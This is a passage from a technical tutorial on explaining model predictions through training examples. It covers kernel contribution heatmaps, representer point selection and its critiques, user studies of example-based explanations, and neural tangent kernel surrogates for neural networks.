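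A **block** is a rectangle where a group of similar new inputs meets a group of similar training examples, such as the two cells of −0.52 in the last row above. Blocks often match classes, but they can also come from a shared camera, laboratory or year. Sorting the columns by source instead of class is a way to check. If the block's cells stay together under one source instead of scattering across several, the model is probably relying on the source.

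One bright cell in an otherwise faint row and column suggests that the training set contains a near-duplicate of the new input. With a Gaussian kernel, the kernel value for the pair will be close to 1, and comparing the two records should confirm the match. If the same item is in both the training and the test data, the test accuracy is too high. A duplicate does not always produce a bright cell, however. In the small example, a new input at exactly 0 would duplicate a training input, but the contribution would be only 0.06. The search for duplicates should therefore use the kernel values rather than the contributions.

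A column that is bright in every row usually belongs to an example with a large coefficient, which means the model fits that example badly. The analyst should check it for a wrong label or a corrupted record and, if there is one, correct or delete the example and refit. Not every such example is faulty. The training examples at 1 and 2 have coefficients of 1.98 and −2.01 because they are neighbours with opposite labels. With a kernel such as (x · x')², a column can also be bright because the example's input values are unusually large, which makes its kernel values large almost everywhere. In that case, its kernel value with itself, k(x_i, x_i), will also be large.

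Averaging each column gives a single score for the whole test set, but it lets opposing contributions cancel and a few large ones dominate. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) describes this problem for influence scores in language models. Its method ranks the training examples separately for each test input and adds up the ranks, which often worked better in the paper's experiments for finding harmful training data.

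When the prediction is positive, a negative cell often belongs to a similar example with a different label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found something comparable in image networks, using gradient-based scores. When a network misclassified an image, the most harmful training images often contained the wrongly predicted class. In one case, the network classified a sheep as a dog, and the two most influential training images were a dalmatian and a picture of a dog and a sheep together. The second picture points to a problem with giving each image a single label. No score would reveal this, so it is worth opening the training examples themselves.

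An example can have a negative cell and still raise the prediction, as in the earlier two-example model with λ = 0.01. In the first row of the table, the example at 2 contributes −0.65, but deleting it and refitting lowers the prediction from 1.15 to 1.03. When a negative cell matters to a decision, computing the deletion effect will show whether the example raises or lowers the prediction.

### Two numbers to print beside each row

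Totals are hard to judge from colours. The reader can use two summary numbers, printed next to the prediction, to judge how far to trust a short list of the brightest cells. We write c_i for the contribution of example i in the row.

The effective number of contributors is

N = (Σ|c_i|)² / Σc_i²

N is m if m examples contribute equal amounts and the rest contribute nothing, and it is close to 1 if one example dominates. In the earlier example with two near-duplicates, the kernel contributions of 2.6125 and −1.8 give an N of about 1.93. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

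The cancellation ratio is

R = Σ|c_i| / |Σc_i|

Let R be the sum of the absolute values of the contributions, divided by the absolute value of the prediction. R equals 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and grows as they offset each other. For contributions of 2.6125 and −1.8, R is about 5.4. When the prediction is positive, the positive contributions add up to (R + 1)/2 times the prediction, about 3.2 times in this example, and the negative ones add up in absolute value to (R − 1)/2 times the prediction, about 2.2 times here.

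When N is large, a top-five list leaves out most of the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the five largest contributions make up at most √(5/N) of the total absolute contribution. For an N of 500, this upper limit is 10%, and the actual share is 1% if 500 examples contribute equally. Most people nevertheless see lists of this kind. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) studies how to choose 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples from a ranking of the whole training set. It considers only examples that support the prediction, so its lists omit the opposing ones.

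When R is large, the examples left off the list can change the explanation of the prediction. The top five contributions might all be positive and add up to several times the prediction, while hundreds of small negative ones cancel most of that total. The list should then include at least the strongest contributors of each sign and the sum of everything it omits.

Both numbers have weaknesses. Splitting one example into ten identical copies multiplies its share of the effective number without adding any information, so near-duplicates should be merged first. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, address the same redundancy when choosing a set of examples. They score a whole set by how much the model's uncertainty about a prediction would grow without it. A second copy of an example adds little to this score, so the score favours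 varied sets.

The cancellation ratio depends on which output value counts as zero. In the small heatmap, the ratios for the four rows are 2.1, 950, 2.1 and 1. The second row is the input at 1.5, where the prediction is almost exactly zero. For a classifier with labels of 1 and −1, a ratio this large means only that the input lies near the class boundary. For a model that predicts house prices, a similar ratio would suggest that the model is badly conditioned or the reference value is poorly chosen.

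Heavy cancellation is best treated as a warning about short lists of training examples, not as proof that the scores are wrong. Yeh and colleagues defined a related ratio for the weights of a neural network, which compares the total size of the training examples' gradients with how far the weights moved. In a small news classifier, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 bias parameters and 2,555 for the other weights. Leaving the biases out made the scores better at identifying examples whose removal changed predictions. But Vitel and Chhabra tested the idea on larger language models, by adding noise to the training data and removing the 30% of examples that scored worst, and found that cancellation was an unreliable guide to which layers gave good scores.

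### Uses in chemistry

Explanations by example are useful to chemists because they can often judge from two molecules' structures whether a comparison makes sense. In *Visual Interpretation of Kernel-Based Prediction Models*, Hansen, Baehrens and colleagues (2011) identified the training compounds that contributed most to each prediction and showed them to the user. Their model was a Gaussian process that predicted the results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. In a questionnaire study of 71 people, the display significantly improved their ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This study remains the most direct evidence that showing contributions from a true kernel model helps users.

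Later work in the field often shows similar compounds without their contributions to the prediction. *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning* retrieves the fifty training molecules with the highest kernel values for each test molecule. This list suits a chemist who wants relevant precedents, but it would be the same for any property predicted with that kernel.

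In chemistry, "heat map" can also mean a colouring of the parts of a molecule, as in *Interpreting linear support vector machine models with heat map molecule coloring*. Such a map divides the prediction among input features instead of training examples, as does a map over the pixels of an image.

### Whether examples help people judge predictions

Experiments on explanation by examples have produced conflicting results, and most of them use nearest neighbours or typical cases instead of computed contributions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications each. Of the six groups, one had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction alone, and four saw different kinds of explanation, one of which was the three nearest training examples. The groups' accuracy did not differ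 significantly, though with about 48 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Eleven participants described the examples as a quick, easy way to compare applications, and another eleven found them lacking in detail and hard to trust fully.

Examples can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured reliance by comparing 274 participants' decisions before and after AI advice. The earlier decision is needed because someone who agrees with a wrong AI may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Explanations that highlighted features, showed examples or did both produced no improvement over advice without an explanation. Those containing examples were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, even though they seemed to make the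 model's predictions easier to interpret.

The choice of examples may be part of the trouble. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023, *PCNN*) asked 60 people to accept or reject an image classifier's identifications of birds. Some participants saw five training images of the predicted species, and others saw one image from each of the five most probable species. The first group was right 54.55% of the time and the second 64.58%. Images from the predicted species tend to resemble the input whether or not the prediction is correct, so they look like confirmation. In an earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, users who saw only such images accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions.

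Medical studies are more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results, across 11 studies. But the review defines these methods broadly, and the strongest study, with 118 participants, tested computer-generated images rather than training examples. The images showed what would have changed the diagnosis. A study with 16 participants found that showing similar cases improved accuracy, and one with 10 found a benefit from presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

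*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) gave clinicians typical X-rays of the condition the AI had diagnosed, to compare with the patient's. This worked better than the other forms of AI assistance in the study, even though all the X-rays provided showed the predicted diagnosis. Clinicians may gain more from such images than lay users because they know which differences matter.

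None of these experiments tested a full heatmap, which suits the analyst better than the person receiving a prediction. That person probably needs only a few training examples with their labels and contributions, as long as the examples include strong contributors from the competing class. The bird study supports this choice most directly. A heatmap makes those examples easy to find.

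## Explaining a neural network through its last layer

A neural network is not a kernel model, but its last layer is usually an ordinary linear model. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights to get a logit for each class. If an analyst treats the earlier layers as a fixed feature map, the algebra of kernel models applies to the layer that remains. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used this to trace the predictions of image classifiers back to training images. Their method, representer point selection, was the first widely used transfer of kernel explanations to deep networks. (Yeh also led the later work on cancellation in language models.)

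### The theorem

Write f_i for the features that the earlier layers compute for training example i, f_t for the features of a test input, and W for the weights of the last layer. (So f now stands for a list of features, not for a fitted function.) The logits for the test input are Φ(x_t) = W f_t. Suppose the training objective is

(1/n) Σ L_i + λ‖W‖²

where L_i is the loss on example i. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, and its part for the last layer gives

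(1/n) Σ (∂L_i/∂Φ_i) f_iᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W and multiplying by f_t gives

Φ(x_t) = Σ α_i (f_i · f_t), with α_i = −(1/2λn) ∂L_i/∂Φ_i

The coefficient α_i has one entry per class, so each logit has its own sum over the training examples. The kernel is the inner product of last-layer features. Each term in the sum is a kernel contribution, which Yeh and colleagues call a representer value.

The classical representer theorem describes a minimiser, which training a deep network can't be expected to find. This version needs only a stationary point and a penalty on the last layer. But it treats the features as fixed, so the sum doesn't account for how the training examples shaped them.

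The sum is exact only if the last layer's gradient is zero. If the gradient is a small matrix G, the same algebra leaves a remainder of G f_t / 2λ in the logits. With λ = 0.001, that multiplies G by 500. Ordinary stochastic training rarely stops close enough to a stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues finish by optimising the last layer alone with a more precise method, such as gradient descent with a line search. A good check is to add up the contributions for a few test inputs and compare the totals with the logits.

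### Why hard examples dominate

For a network trained on the true labels with the cross-entropy loss, the coefficients have the same form as in the softmax kernel model, apart from a different convention for λ:

α_ic = (y_ic − p_c(x_i)) / 2λn

Here y_ic is 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the others, and p_c(x_i) is the network's probability for class c.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has n = 50,000 training images. With λ = 0.001, 2λn is 100. A training image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.99 then has a coefficient of 0.0001 for that class. An image whose correct class gets only 0.10 has a coefficient of 0.009, 90 times as large. If 49,000 images are of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, the second group makes up 2% of the data and 65% of the total of these coefficients.

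The largest contributions therefore tend to come from mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual pictures, much as a support vector machine's explanation consists of borderline cases. The imbalance can be even greater in a network that fits nearly every training picture, because a picture predicted with probability 0.999 has 1,000 times the error of one predicted with probability 0.999999, though both predictions are nearly certain.

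### Networks that are already trained

Most people who want an explanation already have a network, often one trained without the penalty. Retraining it from scratch could produce a network that behaves differently, and the explanation would then be of the wrong model. Yeh and colleagues instead refit the last layer to imitate the original one:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its features and output probabilities.
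2. Starting from the existing last layer, find the weights that minimise the average cross-entropy between the stored probabilities and the new layer's probabilities, plus λ‖W‖².
3. Compute the coefficients from the differences that remain between the two sets of probabilities.
4. For each test input, multiply the coefficients by the inner products f_i · f_t.

Refitting produces a surrogate model that differs from the network only in its last layer. The refitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Yeh and colleagues also give a loss for rectified linear units, the most common kind of hidden unit, which extends the method to the outputs of a hidden layer.

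They checked the surrogate on VGG-16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.001. The whole procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was almost 1 on both training and test images. This is encouraging, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a surrogate that matched the network on confident predictions and did poorly on uncertain ones could still reach a very high correlation.

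Refitting changes what a coefficient means. If p_c(x_i) is the original network's probability and q_c(x_i) is the surrogate's, then

α_ic = (p_c(x_i) − q_c(x_i)) / 2λn

The true label no longer appears in the coefficient. If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.10 and the surrogate reproduces it exactly, the coefficient is zero, whereas training on the true label gave 0.009. A large coefficient now means that the penalty pulled the surrogate's prediction for that example away from the network's.

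With two classes, one can estimate which examples those are. If we simplify by assuming that a small penalty shrinks every difference between the two logits by the same proportion, the probability changes most for examples that the network classifies with a probability of about 0.82. The change is about a fifth as large at 0.99 and zero at 0.5. Under this version, the prominent examples are therefore likely those the network classifies with moderate confidence, whether or not it classifies them correctly.

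### Finding flipped labels

Yeh and colleagues used the true-label version to look for errors in training data. They took the automobile and horse images from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the labels, and fitted a logistic regression, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated inspector then checked the training images in order of the size of their coefficients, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. On average over five random splits, checking in this order uncovered as many flipped labels as checking by influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. Both methods did better than checking images at random.

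This experiment is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem. The coefficient for an example's own label is (1 − p) divided by a constant, so sorting by coefficients is the same as sorting by how badly the model fits each example, and the similarity f_i · f_t isn't used. The experiment shows that badly fitted examples are often mislabelled, but it does not test whether the method finds the right training examples for a particular prediction.

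### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues explained individual predictions on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network to more than 90% test accuracy and refitted its last layer to the network's own outputs. They call training examples that raise a class's logit excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, the strongest excitatory examples were similar pictures of grizzly bears, and the inhibitory ones were similar-looking pictures with other labels. For a rhinoceros, the inhibitory examples included elephants and zebras.

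The terms "excitatory" and "inhibitory" sound more informative than they are. In networks such as ResNet-50, the last-layer features are never negative, so f_i · f_t is never negative either. The sign of a contribution is therefore the sign of its coefficient, which is the same for every test image. When the network is trained on true labels, every training example is excitatory for its own class and inhibitory for all the others. Only the sizes of the contributions can differ between test images.

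In their best-known example, the network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. It also misclassified 8 of the 863 antelope images in the training set, 6 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for all 12 test images mistaken for deer. All four showed antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appeared beside a larger animal. They suggested allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing pictures.

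The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on what the network predicted for the four pictures, because this experiment used the network's own outputs as targets. A negative coefficient for "antelope" means that the surrogate gave the picture a higher antelope probability than the original network did. This is consistent with the conclusion if the network had learned to label these pictures "zebra" or "elephant", since a penalised layer would then shift back towards the antelope features. Checking the network's outputs for the four pictures would show whether it had. A stronger test would be to correct the four labels, retrain and count the antelopes mistaken for deer.

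Yeh and colleagues also tried the method on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For one review that the network classified as negative, the strongest excitatory example was another hostile review. The strongest inhibitory example was a positive review that used harsh words to describe a character in the film.

### Speed and numerical stability

Representer values are faster to compute than influence functions because they need only stored features and inner products, while influence functions need the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Yeh and colleagues timed both on 50 random test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, scoring the whole training set for one test image took an average of 267 seconds with influence functions and 0.10 seconds with representer values, which also needed a single refit of 7 seconds. On the animal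 photographs, the times were 173 and 0.19 seconds, with a refit of 12 seconds. Faster approximations to influence functions have since narrowed the gap.

They also found that for over 30% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every training example had an influence of exactly zero. Their influence scores measure changes in the test loss, which is almost flat when the network is confident and correct. Representer values divide the logit among the training examples, so they do not become zero for this reason.

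### Splitting a pixel map by training example

A sensitivity map shows how much a small change in each pixel of the test image would change a logit. To compute one, the analyst takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. Since the logit is a sum over training examples, so is its gradient:

∂Φ_c(x_t)/∂x_t = Σ α_ic ∂(f_i · f_t)/∂x_t

Each term is a map of which pixels in the test image affect its similarity to one training image. The maps for all the training images add up to the usual sensitivity map.

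For a test photograph of a zebra, the full map concentrated on the animal's face. Yeh and colleagues split it into separate maps for the four most influential training images. The map for the training image with the clearest view of a zebra's face concentrated most strongly on the face, while the other three maps put relatively more weight on the background. A test photograph of a moose gave a similar result. The maps for three training images with distinct views of the animal's body centred on the moose, but the map for a fourth, with more background, did not.

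Such maps partly show what the network treats as similar, which a list of examples does not. However, the evidence for them is two hand-picked photographs. The maps also mark pixels only in the test image, so a reader still has to guess which part of the training image matched.

### The same ranking for every image of a class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two serious faults in the method. When they applied it to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, four different test images with the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order. Similarly, two quite different positive film reviews received the same three training reviews as their explanation.

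The cause is the size of the coefficients relative to the differences in similarity. Let m be the average feature vector of a class, and write the features of a test image in that class as m + d_t. The contribution of example i is then

α_i (f_i · m) + α_i (f_i · d_t)

The first part is the same for every test image in the class. A classifier's last-layer features place images of one class close together, so d_t is small and the second part changes little. If one training example's coefficient is 90 times another's, the second example needs a similarity more than 90 times as large to rank higher, and similarities within a class vary far less than that. Sui and colleagues plotted the ranks for a horses-and-cars classifier and found that the training example's own part, α_i f_i, largely determined them.

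The 12 misclassified antelopes shared four inhibitory images, but these images may not explain the errors. If the ranking for a logit hardly depends on the test image, correctly classified antelopes may well have had the same four images near the top of their rankings. Comparing the two groups would show whether the images had anything to do with the errors.

The other fault is that the ranking depends on λ. For a single test image, Sui and colleagues refitted the last layer with λ set to 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. None of the top three training images at the smallest value appeared in the top three at any larger value. The penalty is added to produce the explanation, so nothing in the original network favors one list over another.

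When λ is very large, the surrogate gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes, and every training example that belongs clearly to a class gets about the same coefficient. The ranking then follows similarity alone, but the surrogate no longer resembles the network. When λ is small, the surrogate is close to the network, but the coefficients vary widely and largely determine the ranking, which therefore depends less on the particular test image. Yeh and colleagues recommend a small λ so that the surrogate matches the network closely. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) followed that advice with λ = 0.003 and reports that small values tend to give the coefficient more influence than the similarity. In its tests, which added up the scores of all the training examples from each data source, the method did well on handwritten characters and failed on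 both versions of CIFAR-10.

### A repair that uses second derivatives

Sui and colleagues remove the penalty altogether. They start from the trained last layer W, where the average gradient of the loss is already close to zero, and take one small step uphill to a nearby set of weights W*. A first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient around W* then gives

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ ∇L_i

where H is the Hessian of the average loss and ∇L_i is the gradient for example i, both taken at W*. Multiplying by f_t splits the original network's logit into one term per training example. Each term is an equal share of W* f_t plus a correction that belongs to that example.

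The equal shares do not affect the ranking, but they add up to nearly the whole logit because W* is very close to W. The terms are therefore better read as a ranking than as amounts. The ranking depends only on the corrections, which are what influence functions would give for the last layer if applied to the logit instead of the loss. Sui and colleagues point out this resemblance. For the three test images they show, the repaired method and influence functions agree on at least three of the top four excitatory examples.

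The inverse Hessian probably explains why the lists now differ between test images. For a single logit, the similarity in each correction becomes f_iᵀ H⁻¹ f_t, which discounts the directions in which most training examples have large features. The part that a whole class has in common then counts for less. (Sui and colleagues write the result as a coefficient times the plain inner product f_i · f_t, but moving H⁻¹ out of the middle is exact only in special cases.)

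In their experiments, the four test images that had shared one list now had four different ones. Changing the size of the uphill step by a factor of 20 left the top three images for a test image unchanged. They also repeated the flipped-label test, with 20–30% of labels flipped. After an inspector checked 40% of the training data, the repaired method had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original on the horses and cars (a 3% improvement) and about 35 more on film reviews (1%). These gains are small, and the test is again weak evidence about individual predictions. The more important result is that the lists now change with the test image.

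The repaired method also works with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and which the original method cannot refit with a penalty. In all three cases shown from German credit data, the past applicants it selected had the same checking-account status as the applicant in question, while those selected by influence functions often did not. The method still assumes that the model was trained close to convergence, so it doesn't suit networks whose developers stopped training early to prevent overfitting.

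### Other penalties

The squared penalty is not the only one that leads to a sum over examples. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derive a version for the lasso, which the classical theorem does not cover. At the lasso's optimum, each nonzero weight θ_j satisfies

(1/n) Σ L'_i x_ij = −λ sign(θ_j)

where L'_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for example i. Multiplying both sides by |θ_j| and rearranging turns θ_j into a sum over the training examples. The prediction becomes

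Σ α_i Σ_j |θ_j| x_ij x_tj, with α_i = −L'_i / λn

The similarity includes only features that the fitted model uses, and weights each by the size of its coefficient. The kernel therefore depends on the fitted weights. The classical theorem assumes a kernel fixed before fitting, so this result does not contradict it.

Tsai and colleagues do the same for a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, common in recommender systems. Their method splits each recommendation in two ways, by similar users and by similar items. It also covers networks whose final step multiplies a user's features by an item's features, where the original method does not apply.

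### Successors and recent tests

Researchers now treat representer point selection mostly as a fast baseline and a starting point for newer methods. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes it as highly efficient because it uses only the last layer's features. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticizes it mainly for this restriction and notes that influence functions can use the entire model.

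*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a close successor called DualDA. It replaces the last layer with a multiclass support vector machine, so many training examples get a coefficient of exactly zero. At the sparsest setting in tests on animal photographs, 0.1% of the training images made essentially all of the contributions. An analyst can choose a less sparse setting, and the best setting varies by task.

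Yolcu and colleagues compared nine methods on three image datasets, and the original representer points had mixed results. The surrogate's predictions closely matched the network's, but on the animal photographs the method was unusually poor at finding mislabelled images, the task its first experiment had relied on. The choice of target may be the reason. If the surrogate is fitted to the network's own outputs, the labels are not used to compute the coefficients, so the coefficients don't show when the network has memorised a wrong label.

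They also tested whether one can shorten a representer explanation after computing it. They kept only the largest coefficients, as many per class as DualDA had support vectors, and set the rest to zero. On the animal photographs and handwritten digits, the surrogate stopped resembling the network even at the mildest level of pruning. The resemblance declined less on CIFAR-10.

Their work also extends the pixel maps by marking the matching regions in both the test image and the training image. In one example, the network correctly classified a wolf, although an ordinary pixel map showed its eyes and snout counting against that class. The strongest opposing training images were all foxes, and the paired maps highlighted the foxes' eyes and snouts. Pictures of wolves with visible snouts supported the classification. The ordinary map had added these two effects together. The researchers also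 erased parts of a handwritten "2". Removing the upper arc, which the maps had highlighted, reduced the contributions of training digits with a similar arc by about 67%, compared with 51% for digits without one, so the arc did matter, though not overwhelmingly.

In language models, the last layer turns a list of features into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes attribution scores from this layer's gradients. At each position in a text, the gradient is the prediction error, which has one entry per vocabulary item, multiplied by the features. The attribution score for two positions is therefore the product of two similarities, one between their errors and one between their features. A representer value, by contrast, uses the training example's error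 but not the test example's.

Matching errors item by item favours texts that share exact words. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", an advertisement for cat food and blankets ranked above "Feline dozing on coverlet". Ran and colleagues added a second score that compares errors by the meaning of the words involved, which reversed the order. Compressing both scores let them search the training data of a model with 32 billion parameters, where two methods based on full gradients ran out of memory.

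They tested retrieval on three tasks: finding texts with a planted trigger word, separating financial from medical texts, and picking out high-quality text. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, their method averaged 0.912 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.737 for the next best. Most of the lead came from the trigger-word task, and a different rival method scored slightly higher on each of the other two. When they hid the trigger texts among a million ordinary documents, only 5.9% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 3.0% for a keyword search.

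Ran and colleagues chose the last layer partly because its gradients are larger than those of a typical inner layer. In the largest model, the squared size of the last layer's gradient was up to 27.8 times the average for the inner layers, so the gradient itself was up to about five times as large. Larger gradients are not necessarily more informative, however. In tests with noisy training data, Vitel and Chhabra found that the middle attention layers identified harmful examples better than the last layer did.

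## Explaining a neural network through a kernel built from its gradients

Last-layer methods treat the earlier layers as fixed, although those layers usually hold most of a network's parameters and training changes them too. A kernel that covers the whole network has to compare inputs using every parameter. It usually does this by comparing the gradient of the network's output at each input, which lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes.

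### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x) for the output of a network with a single output, and ∇f(x) for its gradient with respect to the parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs:

k(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

The tangent kernel's value for x and x' is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction, so a training step that raises the output at x' also raises it at x. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of last-layer features, so the last-layer kernel is one part of the tangent kernel, and the rest comes from the earlier layers.

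Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reviews why this kernel can describe training. Suppose the network learns by gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η. One step changes the parameters by −η Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i). To first order, the output at any input x changes by its gradient times this change in the parameters:

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) k(x, x_i)

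Now assume that the parameters move so little that the kernel stays fixed. At the training inputs, each step multiplies the list of errors by I − ηK, where K is the Gram matrix. The changes at x therefore form a geometric series. If K is invertible and η is small enough for the errors to shrink, the series sums to

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the network's output before training, and f₀ is the list of those outputs at the training inputs. This is kernel ridge regression with λ = 0, fitted to the untrained network's errors on the training examples. Stopping training early has roughly the same effect as a positive λ.

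The term f₀(x) does not come from any training example. A modeller can subtract it if the network starts from random parameters. In a language model adapted to a new task, however, f₀(x) is the pretrained model's output and may make up most of the prediction, so an explanation should list it separately.

### When the parameters barely move

Training in which the kernel stays nearly fixed is called the lazy regime. A network with two parameters, f(x) = abx, shows how this depends on their starting values. Its kernel is (a² + b²)xx'. Suppose training has to raise the output at x = 1 by 1. If a and b both start at 10, their product goes from 100 to 101 and the kernel value at x = x' = 1 goes from 200 to 202. This is a change of 1%, so the training is lazy. If both start at 0.1, the product goes from 0.01 to 1.01 and the kernel value goes from 0.02 to 2.02. The training is not lazy in this case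 because the kernel value becomes 101 times as large.

Very wide networks can be lazy because the change needed to fit the data is spread over so many parameters that each one hardly moves. With suitably scaled random initial weights, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the width grows. This infinite-width kernel depends on the network's architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the training data, so an explanation based on it would use a similarity measure fixed before training.

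The empirical kernel comes from the gradients of a finite network. When an analyst computes it after training, as Tailor and colleagues do for their attribution scores, it reflects the representation the network uses. But the derivation above no longer applies, because it requires the kernel to stay constant throughout training, and in most practical networks the kernel changes. Zhao (2026) makes a related point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning. Regression with the trained kernel is therefore a surrogate model, and an analyst has to measure how faithful it is to the network.

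### Building the surrogate

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, did this for image and text classifiers. Their procedure, in its cheaper form, has five steps:

1. For each training example x_i and each class c, compute g^c(x_i), the gradient of logit c with respect to all the parameters.
2. Shrink every gradient to 10,240 numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix.
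3. Compute the kernel κ between all pairs of training examples, using the formula below.
4. Fit a linear model that takes an input's n kernel values with the training examples and returns one logit per class. The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss on the true labels and produces a coefficient W_ci for each class and training example, plus a constant b_c for each class.
5. For a new input x, compute its kernel values and read off the contribution of example i to logit c, which is W_ci κ(x, x_i) + b_c/n.

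The contributions add up to the surrogate's logit. The share b_c/n is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The kernel is the trace kernel with cosine normalisation:

κ(x, x') = Σ_c g^c(x) · g^c(x') / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x')‖)

where ‖g(x)‖ is the square root of Σ_c ‖g^c(x)‖². The full empirical kernel has a separate value for every pair of classes, which for CIFAR-10 makes a table with 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. The trace kernel keeps only the terms that pair a class with itself and adds them up. This leaves 50,000 rows and a hundredth of the entries.

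The random matrix works because projecting two long vectors onto enough random directions roughly preserves the angle between them. With 10,240 directions, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.01. The saving is large, as these times on a single A100 graphics processor show:

| Network | Trace kernel | Projected trace kernel | Projected pseudo-kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
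| BERT-base, on sentences | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |

Engel and colleagues computed the full trace kernels for these networks one layer at a time, a method they later judged inefficient, so a better program would narrow the gap. The pseudo-kernel in the last column adds up all the logits before taking the gradient. It needs one gradient per example instead of one per class, so it may be the only practical option for a model with thousands of outputs. However, a parameter that raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount contributes nothing to the comparison.

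### How closely the surrogate matched the network

Engel and colleagues measured faithfulness with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. They recorded the probability that the network and the surrogate each gave to the correct class of every test input, then checked whether the two models ranked each pair of inputs in the same order. τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.70 means the models agree on 85% of pairs, and 0.88 means 94%.

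| Network and data | Network's test accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two digits | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, two digits | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, two CIFAR-10 classes | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, two kinds of clothing | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
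| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, grammatical acceptability | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

Each two-class row is an average over 100 networks, and the BERT-base row is an average over four. All the surrogates here use the full trace kernel.

These values are hard to judge without a baseline. Engel and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two unrelated models are nearly always right about two equally common classes. The models would agree on the order of every pair from different classes and half the pairs from the same class, which gives a τ of 0.5. This baseline applies to a two-class model scored on the probability of one fixed class. If the score is instead the probability of the correct class, most scores are close to 1, and the baseline depends on how much unrelated models agree on which inputs are difficult.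 Comparing two networks trained from different random starts would measure the baseline and show how much of a τ of 0.7 is specific to the network being explained.

Earlier studies often judged a kernel surrogate by whether its test accuracy equalled the network's. This is a weak test, because two models that are each 93% accurate can make their mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 14% of the test set. The comparison of kernels on ResNet18 shows the problem clearly:

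| Kernel | τ, ResNet18 | Accuracy difference, ResNet18 (points) | Shared errors, ResNet18 | τ, BERT-base | Shared errors, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
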